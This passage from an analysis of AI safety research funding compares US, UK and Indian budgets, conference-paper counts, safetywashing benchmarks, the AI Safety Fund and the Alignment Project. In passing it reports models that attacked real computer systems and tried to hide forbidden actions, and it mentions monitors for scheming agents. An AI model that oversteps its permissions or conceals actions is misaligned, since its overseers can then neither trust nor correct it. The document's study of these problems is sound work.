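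The count missed some of DeepMind's work on interacting AI systems, because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. It also gives a short experiment the same weight as three years of work by a large team.

Companies have since filled at least one of the gaps that Delaney and colleagues identified. They had published nothing on controlling untrusted models by July 2024, but two years later OpenAI was monitoring its own agents for misbehaviour. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to take up this subject once outsiders showed that it was promising. That is encouraging for problems that first appear in a mild form, but less so for a problem that might first appear in a system too powerful to switch off.

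Companies and philanthropists had not filled the funding gap for safety by design on their own. By 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious science, had backed one version of the approach with £59 million.

### What the companies said in 2026

OpenAI's account of its gift to the Alignment Project, which Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) dates to 19 February, supports part of the critics' case. The company believes it is well placed to do alignment research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It concedes that AI companies have no such advantage in many other kinds of research, and that exploratory ideas "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". It also wants outsiders to pursue ideas unlike its own, in case today's main methods stop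 working on more capable systems.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Before that, it had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by taking them apart and working out what each part does. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

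Lindsey's reasons for this choice concern safety rather than sales, though it looks like the drift towards quick results that critics describe. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss signs of trouble. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. A patient philanthropist who knew these facts might well have made the same choice. The team is still doing some basic science.

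Goodfire, a start-up, kept pursuing complete understanding after some others gave up. In October 2026 its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons (the basic units of a neural network) in large language models each have one main function, which would make the models much easier to understand than many researchers had feared. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it.

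So private money kept ambitious interpretability research going after two large companies had turned to nearer-term problems. But interpretability is a favourable case because it is also commercially useful, and critics would want to see investors support research that has no commercial use.

### Whether slow research would arrive in time

Private money can't make a slow project succeed if very powerful AI arrives before the project produces results, and some researchers have changed direction for this reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which long studied the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents, moved away from that work because it doubted that significant results would come in time.

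Resolution also thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, but draws a different conclusion. It wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, so that theory that might once have taken decades could be ready sooner. It argues that current models can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check whether a result is true than researchers trying to improve a test score.

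A faster project can be the better choice for society even at a much higher yearly risk that events will make its results worthless. In the earlier example, the fifteen-year Project B was the better choice only if that risk was below about 5%. If automation cut the project to five years and changed nothing else, the limit would rise to about 23%.

But automation also speeds up the development of powerful AI. Suppose that, at today's pace, a safety method is R years away and the system that needs it is C years away. If automation makes safety research s times as fast and AI development c times as fast, the method arrives first only if

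R/s < C/c, or s/c > R/C

With R = 15 and C = 5, safety research has to speed up more than three times as much as AI development. If both sped up equally, the method would be just as late relative to the system as before.

AI development has a head start. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from start to finish, under human supervision. By August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company.

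Safety researchers can use similar models, but they have to pay for computing power. Resolution's last $52 million depends on two things, one of which is computing power. If computing power becomes the main limit on safety research, a shortage of able people will be a weaker reason for governments to hold back, because governments can buy computing power.

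## How much public money reaches safety research, and how it is counted

Budgets in the United States, the United Kingdom and India show each government's planned AI spending and the share that goes to certain bodies and programmes with a safety role. They don't show how much pays for long-horizon safety research, so that figure has to be estimated. For one American funder, estimates of the safety share of AI spending range from 2.5% to 18%, depending on what counts as safety.

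### Grants from the National Science Foundation

That range comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, a study of NSF grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. NSF had published no overview of its own. The researchers searched the records of its computer science directorate, the foundation's main source of AI grants, for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". They found about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI.

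They drew 100 grants at random from each year, read the 500 titles and abstracts, and excluded those not about AI. They sorted the rest by hand according to their main purpose. Grants counted as "trustworthy AI" if they aimed to make models easier to interpret, more robust, fairer, or better at protecting privacy. The remaining grants aimed to make AI more capable or to apply it to another subject, such as the climate.

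| What counts as safety | Share of AI money |
|---|---|
| Programmes devoted to trustworthy AI | 2.5% |
| Grants mainly about robustness | About 6% |
| Grants mainly about any of the four purposes | 10–15% |
| Grants at least partly about any of the four | About 18% |

The 2.5% is about $20 million of the nearly $800 million a year that NSF spent on all AI research, while the other figures are shares of the computer science directorate's AI grants. Even allowing for this difference, most of the money for trustworthy AI seems to have gone through general competitions, so counting only the dedicated programmes would miss it.

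But 10–15% is far too high as an estimate of long-horizon safety research, because it includes fairness and privacy, which matter mostly for systems already in use. Counting only grants for robustness or interpretability gives a share of about 8%. The true share was probably much lower, because robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, the largest category in most years, is useful in driverless cars today.

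The sample is also small. Even if all 100 grants in a year had been about AI and the same size, a share of 12% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The real margin was wider, because some of the grants were not about AI and a few large ones could move the total. The study therefore can't show whether the share rose or fell within the 10–15% range. In the study's figures, privacy research grew from almost nothing in 2018 to 5% or 6% of the money in 2022, but some of that growth may be due to chance.

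More recent budget figures are less informative. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, reports that NSF has asked for $655.2 million for AI in 2027 but gives no separate figure for safety. The administration also wants to cut NSF's total budget by 54.7%, to about $4 billion. NSF expects it would then fund 7% of proposals instead of 18%, so a safety researcher's proposal would be much less likely to be funded even if safety kept its share of the AI money.

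### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The administration wants to spend more on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress's instructions for 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, reserved at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and allowed up to $10 million of that for CAISI.

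NIST has requested $73 million for AI in 2027, up from $56 million. Nearly all of the increase is for CAISI, whose budget would rise from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's new total at $28 million, apparently because it counts the whole $17 million increase as CAISI's, including about $1 million of routine adjustments. The same request would cut funding for NIST's quantum research by 32%.

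NIST's first stated reason for the increase is to "accelerate AI innovation, global adoption of American AI" and American dominance over foreign competitors. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of what American and foreign systems can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

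Almost all of this is near-term safety work, justified partly as help for deployment. The performance target also measures near-term work. With the extra money, NIST promises to publish eight test reports in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029, compared with four or five a year without it. A CAISI researcher who spent three years on a hard control problem would add nothing to that count. Of the 34 new posts, five are for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists, and two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations.

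Testing also has organised supporters. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations sent Congress a letter asking for more money for NIST. Several AI safety groups signed it, as did the software company Workday and a software trade association. Long-horizon research has fewer organised supporters, as Olson's account of lobbying would predict.

Congress has not agreed to the increase. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment to that effect but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much was needed. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that negotiations over the 2027 budget continued in November, with temporary funding due to run out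 on 11 December.

All these sums are small compared with the funding for using AI. At the July hearing, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, pledged $5 billion to promote AI in scientific research, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. That is about 185 times CAISI's requested budget. However, the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, which might have spent some of it on similar projects anyway.

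### The United Kingdom

Britain spends much more on the AI Security Institute, its equivalent of CAISI. DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. The annual amount is about $80 million at recent exchange rates, eight times what CAISI received in 2026.

UKRI, meanwhile, has £1.6 billion for AI over the same four years. The institute's share of the two combined is

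240 / (1,600 + 240) ≈ 13%

This is a generous estimate of the share for safety, and a very generous one for long-horizon research. Much of the institute's work is near-term, and DSIT's plan doesn't say how much of the £240 million is for alignment. If a quarter of that money went to long-horizon research, the long-horizon share would be 3.3%, and if half did, it would be 6.5%.

The £1.6 billion is also only part of what Britain spends on AI. It excludes what the UK government calls "significant additional AI investment" elsewhere in UKRI's budget, as well as spending by other departments, such as the money for AI that reads X-rays in hospitals. If this spending were included, the institute's share would be below 13%.

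Other omissions understate safety funding. Part of UKRI's £1.6 billion will pay for safety research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency's £59 million for safety by design is almost as much as a quarter of the institute's four-year budget, so adding it could nearly double a low estimate that counts only that quarter as long-horizon spending.

The plan is also out of date, because the autumn 2026 budget gave the institute an extra £120 million. If the institute receives all of it by 2030 and nothing else changes, its share of the combined total will rise from 13% to 18%. The new money is for studying and testing AI systems, so it may do little for slower research.

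DSIT described the £60 million a year planned before this increase as enough to maintain the institute's current operations, but the institute had received £66 million in 2025/26. With inflation of 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Over those years, UKRI's total budget was due to rise by 8% and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's by 82%.

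### India

India's official figures suggest the smallest share of the three countries. In March 2024, the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion; a crore is ten million). *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's answer to a question in parliament, shows how the government divided the budget.

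| Part of the mission | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, to build Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up finance | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies as for safety. By December 2024, the ministry had chosen eight projects for the safety programme. Three concern bias or fairness, and others cover privacy, explaining a model's decisions, and auditing. One, on making generative models forget what they have learned, might eventually help remove dangerous knowledge from more powerful systems. None of the titles mentions keeping control of future AI, so the share for long-horizon research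 is probably close to zero.

India has spent these allocations much more slowly than planned. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* reports that the mission spent only ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25, less than the safety programme's five-year allocation. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26 but later cut its estimate to ₹800 crore. The budget for 2026–27 is ₹1,000 crore. If the government spends all of that, the mission will have used about ₹1,819 crore after three budget years, or 18% of the total.

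The safety share of actual spending could therefore be quite different from 0.2%. It would be 1.1% if the government had paid out the whole ₹20.46 crore by then, and zero if it had paid out none of it. Takshashila thinks that computing subsidies account for much of the spending so far and that the mission's other parts have received little. It puts these subsidies at more than ₹1,100 crore. That exceeds the mission's recorded spending up to March 2026, so the figure probably includes subsidies the government had promised but not yet paid.

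The same gap between plans and spending exists elsewhere. NIST had $51 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million. It expected to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's allocation. DSIT warns that its own figures may not match what it eventually spends.

Britain's 13% share for safety is 65 times India's 0.2%, but much of that gap comes from what each total includes. India's total includes computers, training and finance for start-ups, while the British total leaves out much of the government's spending on such things. Comparing India's safety programme only with its innovation centre raises safety's share to 1.0%, which is still far below Britain's.

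### What conference papers add

Another way to measure the field is to count papers. In 2026, researchers classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and found 2,328 on AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, use each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. This definition of safety is narrower than the one in the study of NSF grants, because fairness has its own class. The classes still overlap. A paper on why a model invents facts could go under safety or reliability, and a different prompt might change its class.

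The language model also sorted the safety papers by subject. Interpretability had the most, with 657, followed by alignment training with 457. Together these make up nearly half of the total, and they could be either long-horizon or near-term work. Scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't judge themselves, had 164. Only nine papers were about controlling models that may be misaligned, a subject that companies had also neglected in their published papers up to July 2024.

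Safety's share of papers rose to 8.3%, but its share of the money may differ. One paper may take a graduate student a few months, while another uses computing power worth millions of pounds. Counting conference papers also misses a lot of safety research, which often appears first in reports, blog posts and workshops. Companies pay for some of the papers, and 107 had at least one author from Google DeepMind.

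The researchers did look for signs of who had funded the work. About 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder they had listed as active in safety, and 120 named Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in their acknowledgements. But only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that they could check had such a link, so most of the recent growth came from people outside the specialist organisations.

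Some of these people probably work at universities on ordinary public grants. If so, collective funders are paying for more safety research than their budget headings suggest, which would weaken the critics' case. The count can't confirm this because it doesn't systematically include grants from research councils. A new study of NSF grants that ran the same kind of classifier on every abstract, instead of 100 a year, would be much more informative.

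### Capability research with a safety label

Some of the growth in the number of safety papers could also come from relabelling other research as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether standard AI safety tests measure anything other than general ability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

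They began with the scores of a few dozen language models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and rescaled them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they found the first principal component, which is the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's score on this mix was its capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

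Next they ranked the models by capability and again by their scores on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. With m models and no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose there are five models, and the two rankings differ only because the top two models have swapped places. Then Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A correlation near 1 means that the safety benchmark mostly picks out the more capable models. Near 0, it measures something else, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure.

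| Benchmark | What earns a model a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
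| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general ability. A public grant to raise scores on one of these might pay for improvements that companies would achieve anyway by training a larger model. Public money is better spent on the benchmarks that correlate negatively with general ability, because ordinary development makes the problems they measure worse.

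Robustness, the largest category of trustworthy-AI research in the study of NSF grants, includes work on both sides of this division. Scores on one robustness benchmark, made up of natural photographs that are difficult for vision models, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, so a grant for coping with unfamiliar images may well have funded capability research. For images that an attacker had deliberately altered, the correlation was −0.42. The 6% for robustness includes both kinds of project, and the abstracts may not be clear enough to tell them apart.

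This finding is a correlation across different models, so it doesn't prove that any particular method makes AI more capable. Researchers can test an oversight method on QuALITY while keeping the model the same, so that a better score reflects the method. Ren and colleagues accept this, but say researchers have often ignored such rules in later work. The models in the study are also old now, and the correlations may have changed.

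They also suggest, without having examined any grants, that researchers describe capability work as safety to please grantmakers. This is plausible, since scientists who need money have good reason to use a funder's preferred terms. The "around half" figure refers to benchmarks and does not apply to budgets. Counting can also miss safety work within capability grants. An NSF grant aimed mainly at a more capable model may also have made that model easier to interpret, which is why the estimate rises to 18% when secondary aims are counted.

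### Why a small share may still be right

Even if all these questions were settled and a government turned out to spend exactly 1% of its AI budget on long-horizon safety research, whether that is too little would depend on how much an extra pound would achieve there compared with elsewhere, and on who else funds it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. A government has £100 million to divide between safety research and deployment. As in the model of free-riding, it values a total of T spent on safety at a√T, and it values a total of D spent on deployment at b√D. The best split is the one where an extra pound does equal good in both:

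a/(2√T) = b/(2√D), so T/D = (a/b)²

If a is a third of b, safety should get one pound for every nine spent on deployment. But T includes money from private donors, so the government should spend less when they give more. The table gives the best level of public spending on safety, in millions of pounds.

| Private spending on safety | If a is a third of b | If a equals b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
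| 5 | 5.5 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 45 |

When private funding is £10 million, whether a 1% share is ideal or a serious failure depends on how highly a government values safety research, and the share alone can't show which government's valuation is right.

Private money for deployment has the opposite effect. If companies in the last row also spend £100 million on deployment, the first government should raise its own safety spending from £1 million to £11 million, because deployment is already well funded. This case is more realistic, since private investors spend far more on building and selling AI than donors give to safety. It gives critics a better argument than the low percentages do, provided that private and public deployment money buy similar things. Some private spending, such as on a start-up's sales team, is a poor substitute for public spending on things like hospital scanners.

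The safety share can also change while safety spending stays the same. Computers are expensive compared with theorists, so a government that buys a large data centre can halve the share, while one that cuts everything except safety research can double it. Any target, such as the one-third share that some researchers have proposed, would need rules about what counts towards both safety spending and the total.

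Good proposals that go unfunded would be more direct evidence of a shortage. Before OpenAI's gift, the Alignment Project had more good proposals than it could fund. But good proposals go unfunded in other fields too. In 2021, NSF's director told Congress that the foundation was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support. To show that collective funders neglect safety in particular, critics would need evidence that these funders reject safety proposals more often than equally good proposals in other fields, or that the rejected safety proposals would have done more good.

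## What pooled AI safety funds have paid for

Budgets show how much collective funders plan to spend on safety, but seldom what the money buys. Two pooled funds, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, have published enough about their rules and grants to show some of what they have funded. This information can show whether shared safety money goes to near-term work or long-horizon research, but not whether funders prefer deployment, because both funds pay only for safety research.

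A fund can shift towards quick results because its managers start choosing quicker projects, or because its backers pay for slow research once and then stop. The difference matters to critics because a change of topic is usually a decision about what is worth funding, whereas a fund may fail to open a new round only because someone resigned or the money ran out.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Together they committed more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund with advice from outside experts, experienced grantmakers and people from AI companies.

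The backers wanted near-term safety work from the start. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the money would mainly pay for new tests of AI models and for *red teaming*, in which researchers probe a system to find what harm it could do. The companies saw the fund as an important part of keeping a promise they had made to the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models.

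Meridian gave the first grants in 2024 to researchers it had approached. It would fund only research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rule excludes pure theory and makes it hard to study problems that might appear only in more powerful systems. But outsiders rarely get access to unreleased models, so the rule may just reflect what they could study.

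In late 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited proposals on biological risks, cyber attacks and AI agents. Its *RFP* (2024) on agents limited projects to one year and $500,000. Assessors would look for results usable in real-world settings and a clear timeline with milestones. The call on biological risks had the same one-year limit, with budgets of up to $600,000. The fifteen-year Project B in the earlier example would not have qualified. The call on agents did invite research on scalable oversight, so researchers could propose work on a long-horizon subject if they could do something useful within a year.

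### What the 11 grants were for

More than 100 teams applied to the AI Safety Fund, and 11 won a total of more than $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists their project titles. The table groups the projects by the four uses of money.

| Recipient | Subject | Use of money |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biological risks | Near-term safety |
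| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and their attackers | Near-term safety |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Near-term safety |
| University of Illinois | Cyber risks from agents that can operate a computer | Near-term safety |
| Nemesys Insights | How far AI helps people attack industrial control systems | Near-term safety |
| Morgan State University | How people do cybersecurity work with and without AI | Near-term safety |
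| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed with AI | Near-term safety or capability |
| Apollo Research | Monitors for AI agents that scheme | Near-term or long-horizon safety |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents | Near-term or long-horizon safety |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | Near-term or long-horizon safety |
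| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats | Deployment |

Six of the 11 projects are near-term safety work, and none is clearly long-horizon research. Apollo's project comes close, because scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own aims, is one of long-horizon researchers' main worries. Apollo is building "black box" monitors, which judge an agent only by its visible behaviour. These may help with today's agents but fail against cleverer ones.

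The California project counts as deployment, like Britain's centre for finding weak points in infrastructure, because it uses AI to address a danger other than AI. If the threats it addresses are proteins designed with AI, near-term safety would be a fairer label. Titles alone are weak evidence for classifying the grants. The Forum also published only the total amount, so six of the 11 grants may not account for six elevenths of the money.

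Two of the grants concern groups of interacting AI systems, one of the gaps that Delaney and colleagues found in companies' published research. Companies therefore helped pay, through a pooled fund, for work they published little of themselves. A $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety followed in June 2026, but it is too recent to judge by its results.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two sets of test questions that the fund's earlier grants had already produced. SecureBio wrote 322 questions, many with photographs from real experiments, to test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts about dangerous bacteria. Economists say a collective funder should pay for shared tests like these, because free-riding might have kept any one company from paying for them.

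SecureBio and Nemesys both won funding again in the next round. They may well have had the best proposals, but a fund can also become cautious this way without anyone intending it, because a team that has delivered a benchmark is a safer choice than a theorist with nothing to show after a year.

### What happened to the rest of the money

In June 2025, the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. The Forum had invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds on an older version of its *AI Safety Fund* page. By August 2026, it had removed the invitation and said it would spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles to progress in safety and security.

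The fund already favoured short, practical projects under Meridian, so its shift towards quick results looks small, and the Forum's takeover cannot have caused that preference. The takeover did remove the independent administrator between the companies and the grants. The Forum's board members all work for its member companies, and a narrow brief gives them more say over each project than an open competition would.

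There are also practical reasons for the decision. The second round used around half of the original commitment, and the first round had already cost money. Asking 100 teams to write proposals makes little sense when there is money for only a handful of projects. An "urgent" obstacle could also turn out to be a long-horizon one if people expect powerful AI soon.

It is harder to explain why nobody refilled the fund. The Forum put the fund's size at more than $10 million in both October 2023 and August 2026, so any new contributions were probably small. AI companies' revenues grew enormously over those years, but some of the same companies had by then put money into a different fund.

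### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (about $20 million). Its first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and several philanthropic and investment funds. The sum was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024.

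OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and three others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million was about three quarters of the combined amount that four companies and four philanthropic partners had promised the AI Safety Fund.

The two funds set quite different terms.

| | AI Safety Fund, calls of late 2024 | Alignment Project, call of 2025 |
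|---|---|---|
| Usual maximum grant | $500,000 or $600,000 | £1 million |
| Length of project | One year at most | 6 to 24 months recommended, but 4 to 6 months if the institute itself pays |
| Theory | Research must apply directly to the most advanced models | Equal standing with experiments |
| Milestones | Part of the proposal | Monthly payments depend on them |
| Successful proposals | 11 of more than 100 | 60 of more than 800 |

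The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications. Each shortlisted team then spent several weeks improving its plan and budget with help from a member of the institute's staff. These staff could not sit on the panel that assessed the final proposals, because they might have favoured projects they had worked on. Sixty projects won grants, which averaged about £450,000.

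The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* requires every proposal to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and to come from a team that is likely to deliver. The innovation criterion should help unusual ideas, which reviewers in the medical-school experiment tended to mark down. The actionability criterion could hurt them, since it calls for clear, tangible outputs and some thought about what industry or regulators need. For example, a proof that a certain kind of alignment method can never work would be useful to other theorists, but its author might struggle to describe it as actionable.

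Each backer could also score proposals by its own criteria, which could let a company pay only for research that suits its products. This arrangement is a little like the menu of research that EPRI offered electric utilities. According to Business Today, OpenAI said its gift would not influence how the institute chose projects.

### What the first 60 grants covered

The grants went to mathematicians, economists, cognitive scientists and learning theorists, among others. In *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment*, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford will study in general terms how training can produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI. For example, they are interested in what happens if a designer can make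 an AI system forget something, which no employer can do to an employee. Both projects are long-term safety research.

Pooled funding has also gone to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for an AI system with two parts. One part proposes hypotheses and the other checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce any incentive to deceive. The project falls under safety by design, one of the areas Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

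Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which helps set the project's research direction. The institute used a separate assessment panel and told applicants it would take conflicts of interest into account. The field is so small that a fund that excluded its advisers' organisations would lose some of its best applicants.

Other grants are harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are testing an *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new one should follow a known probability distribution, so a developer might be able to steer training towards a safer model. It might also make training faster and the model better, in which case the grant will also have paid for capability research.

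The institute picked three of these examples to show the range of its grants, and Stanford wrote about its own staff, so the examples are not a fair sample. The share of the 60 grants that went to theory could be higher or lower than they suggest. Even so, these projects are much slower and more speculative than anything the AI Safety Fund announced. The institute intended this, writing in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

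### Short grants for slow research

Of the Alignment Project's funders, the government favored the shortest projects. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months. It told applicants that it had no preference between immediate and long-term results and would consider longer projects, but that a grant was not meant to support a doctoral student for the full four years.

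The recommendation may be due more to accounting than to impatience. The institute planned to choose the winners by mid-November 2025 and wanted them to start about two weeks after signing, so a four-month project would end around 31 March, when the British financial year closes. Departments often struggle to carry unspent money into the next year.

A long project can survive on short grants if funders keep renewing them. Suppose a research programme needs fifteen years and has an 80% chance of renewal each time a grant runs out. With two-year grants it needs seven renewals, and its chance of reaching the end is

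0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

With five-year grants, the project needs only two renewals, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.8² = 64%. A one-year benchmark project needs no renewals. A funder that treats every proposal the same way will therefore finish most of its quick projects and lose most of its slow ones.

### The second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, both it and the UK government said that applications for the next round would open that summer. In March, the institute's *Our priority research areas* still said to expect a summer opening. By August, the institute said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

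The institute gave no reason in the notice and does not appear to have published one elsewhere. Critics could reasonably see this as the pattern they describe, in which a government pays for slow research once, announces it at a summit and moves on, though several other explanations are at least as likely.

The institute says it awarded more than £27 million in the first round, which was everything the backers had put in, so a second round would have meant asking 16 organisations for more. Free-riding is a risk whenever a fund has to ask its backers for more money, which a research council with a settled four-year budget doesn't have to do.

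The institute may also have been short of people. Its researchers had agreed to supervise the first projects, usually with a monthly call, so 60 projects would mean about 60 calls a month. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when the fund opened, later left to found Resolution. There is also a good scientific case for waiting, since many of the first projects would have had little to report by the summer.

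The UK AI Security Institute had already run Systemic Safety Grants, for work on how AI affects systems such as financial markets and energy grids, and a Challenge Fund, for research on subjects such as misuse and cyber attacks. Much of this was near-term safety work. In May 2026, the institute's *Grants* page listed the Systemic Safety Grants as closed, with no date for another competition. The institute seems to prefer starting new schemes to repeating old ones, whatever the subject. If so, the missing round is weak evidence of its attitude to slow research.

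The funder's next academic grants will be better evidence of whether its priorities have changed. If they pay for alignment theory under another name, the change in August was only administrative. But critics will have a clear example of a collective funder moving away from long-horizon research if the grants cover only cyber attacks and misuse.

### Consortia that share work or standards

Some groups of companies cooperate on AI without pooling grant money. In February 2024, the Frontier Model Forum became a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, whose members contribute work instead of paying into a common fund. This makes the consortium cheap to join but hard to assess, because a company can send fewer or less experienced people without a cut appearing in any budget. MCC had this problem in the 1980s, when its members kept their best researchers instead of sending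 them.

Companies also cooperate to make AI easier to deploy. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block helped found the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to maintain shared standards for connecting AI agents to other software. Members benefit almost at once because their agents can work with more products from other companies. Backers of the Alignment Project may wait years for a result that their rivals can also use. A standards body should therefore keep its members more easily, even if those members care just as much about safety.

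### How much two funds can show

Neither the AI Safety Fund nor the Alignment Project has followed its last open competition with another. To see how much this should count in the critics' favour, suppose that if they are right, a pooled safety fund has an 80% chance of stalling in this way. If they are wrong, suppose the chance is still 50%, because funds of every kind stall for ordinary reasons. The probability that both funds stall is then 0.8² = 64% if the critics are right and 0.5² = 25% if they are wrong. Somebody who started out undecided should now think the critics are right with probability

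0.64 / (0.64 + 0.25) ≈ 72%

These percentages are invented, and even 72% is probably too high because the calculation treats the funds as independent. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences (Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation) gave money to both. If one of them lost interest in pooled funds, both funds would lose a donor.

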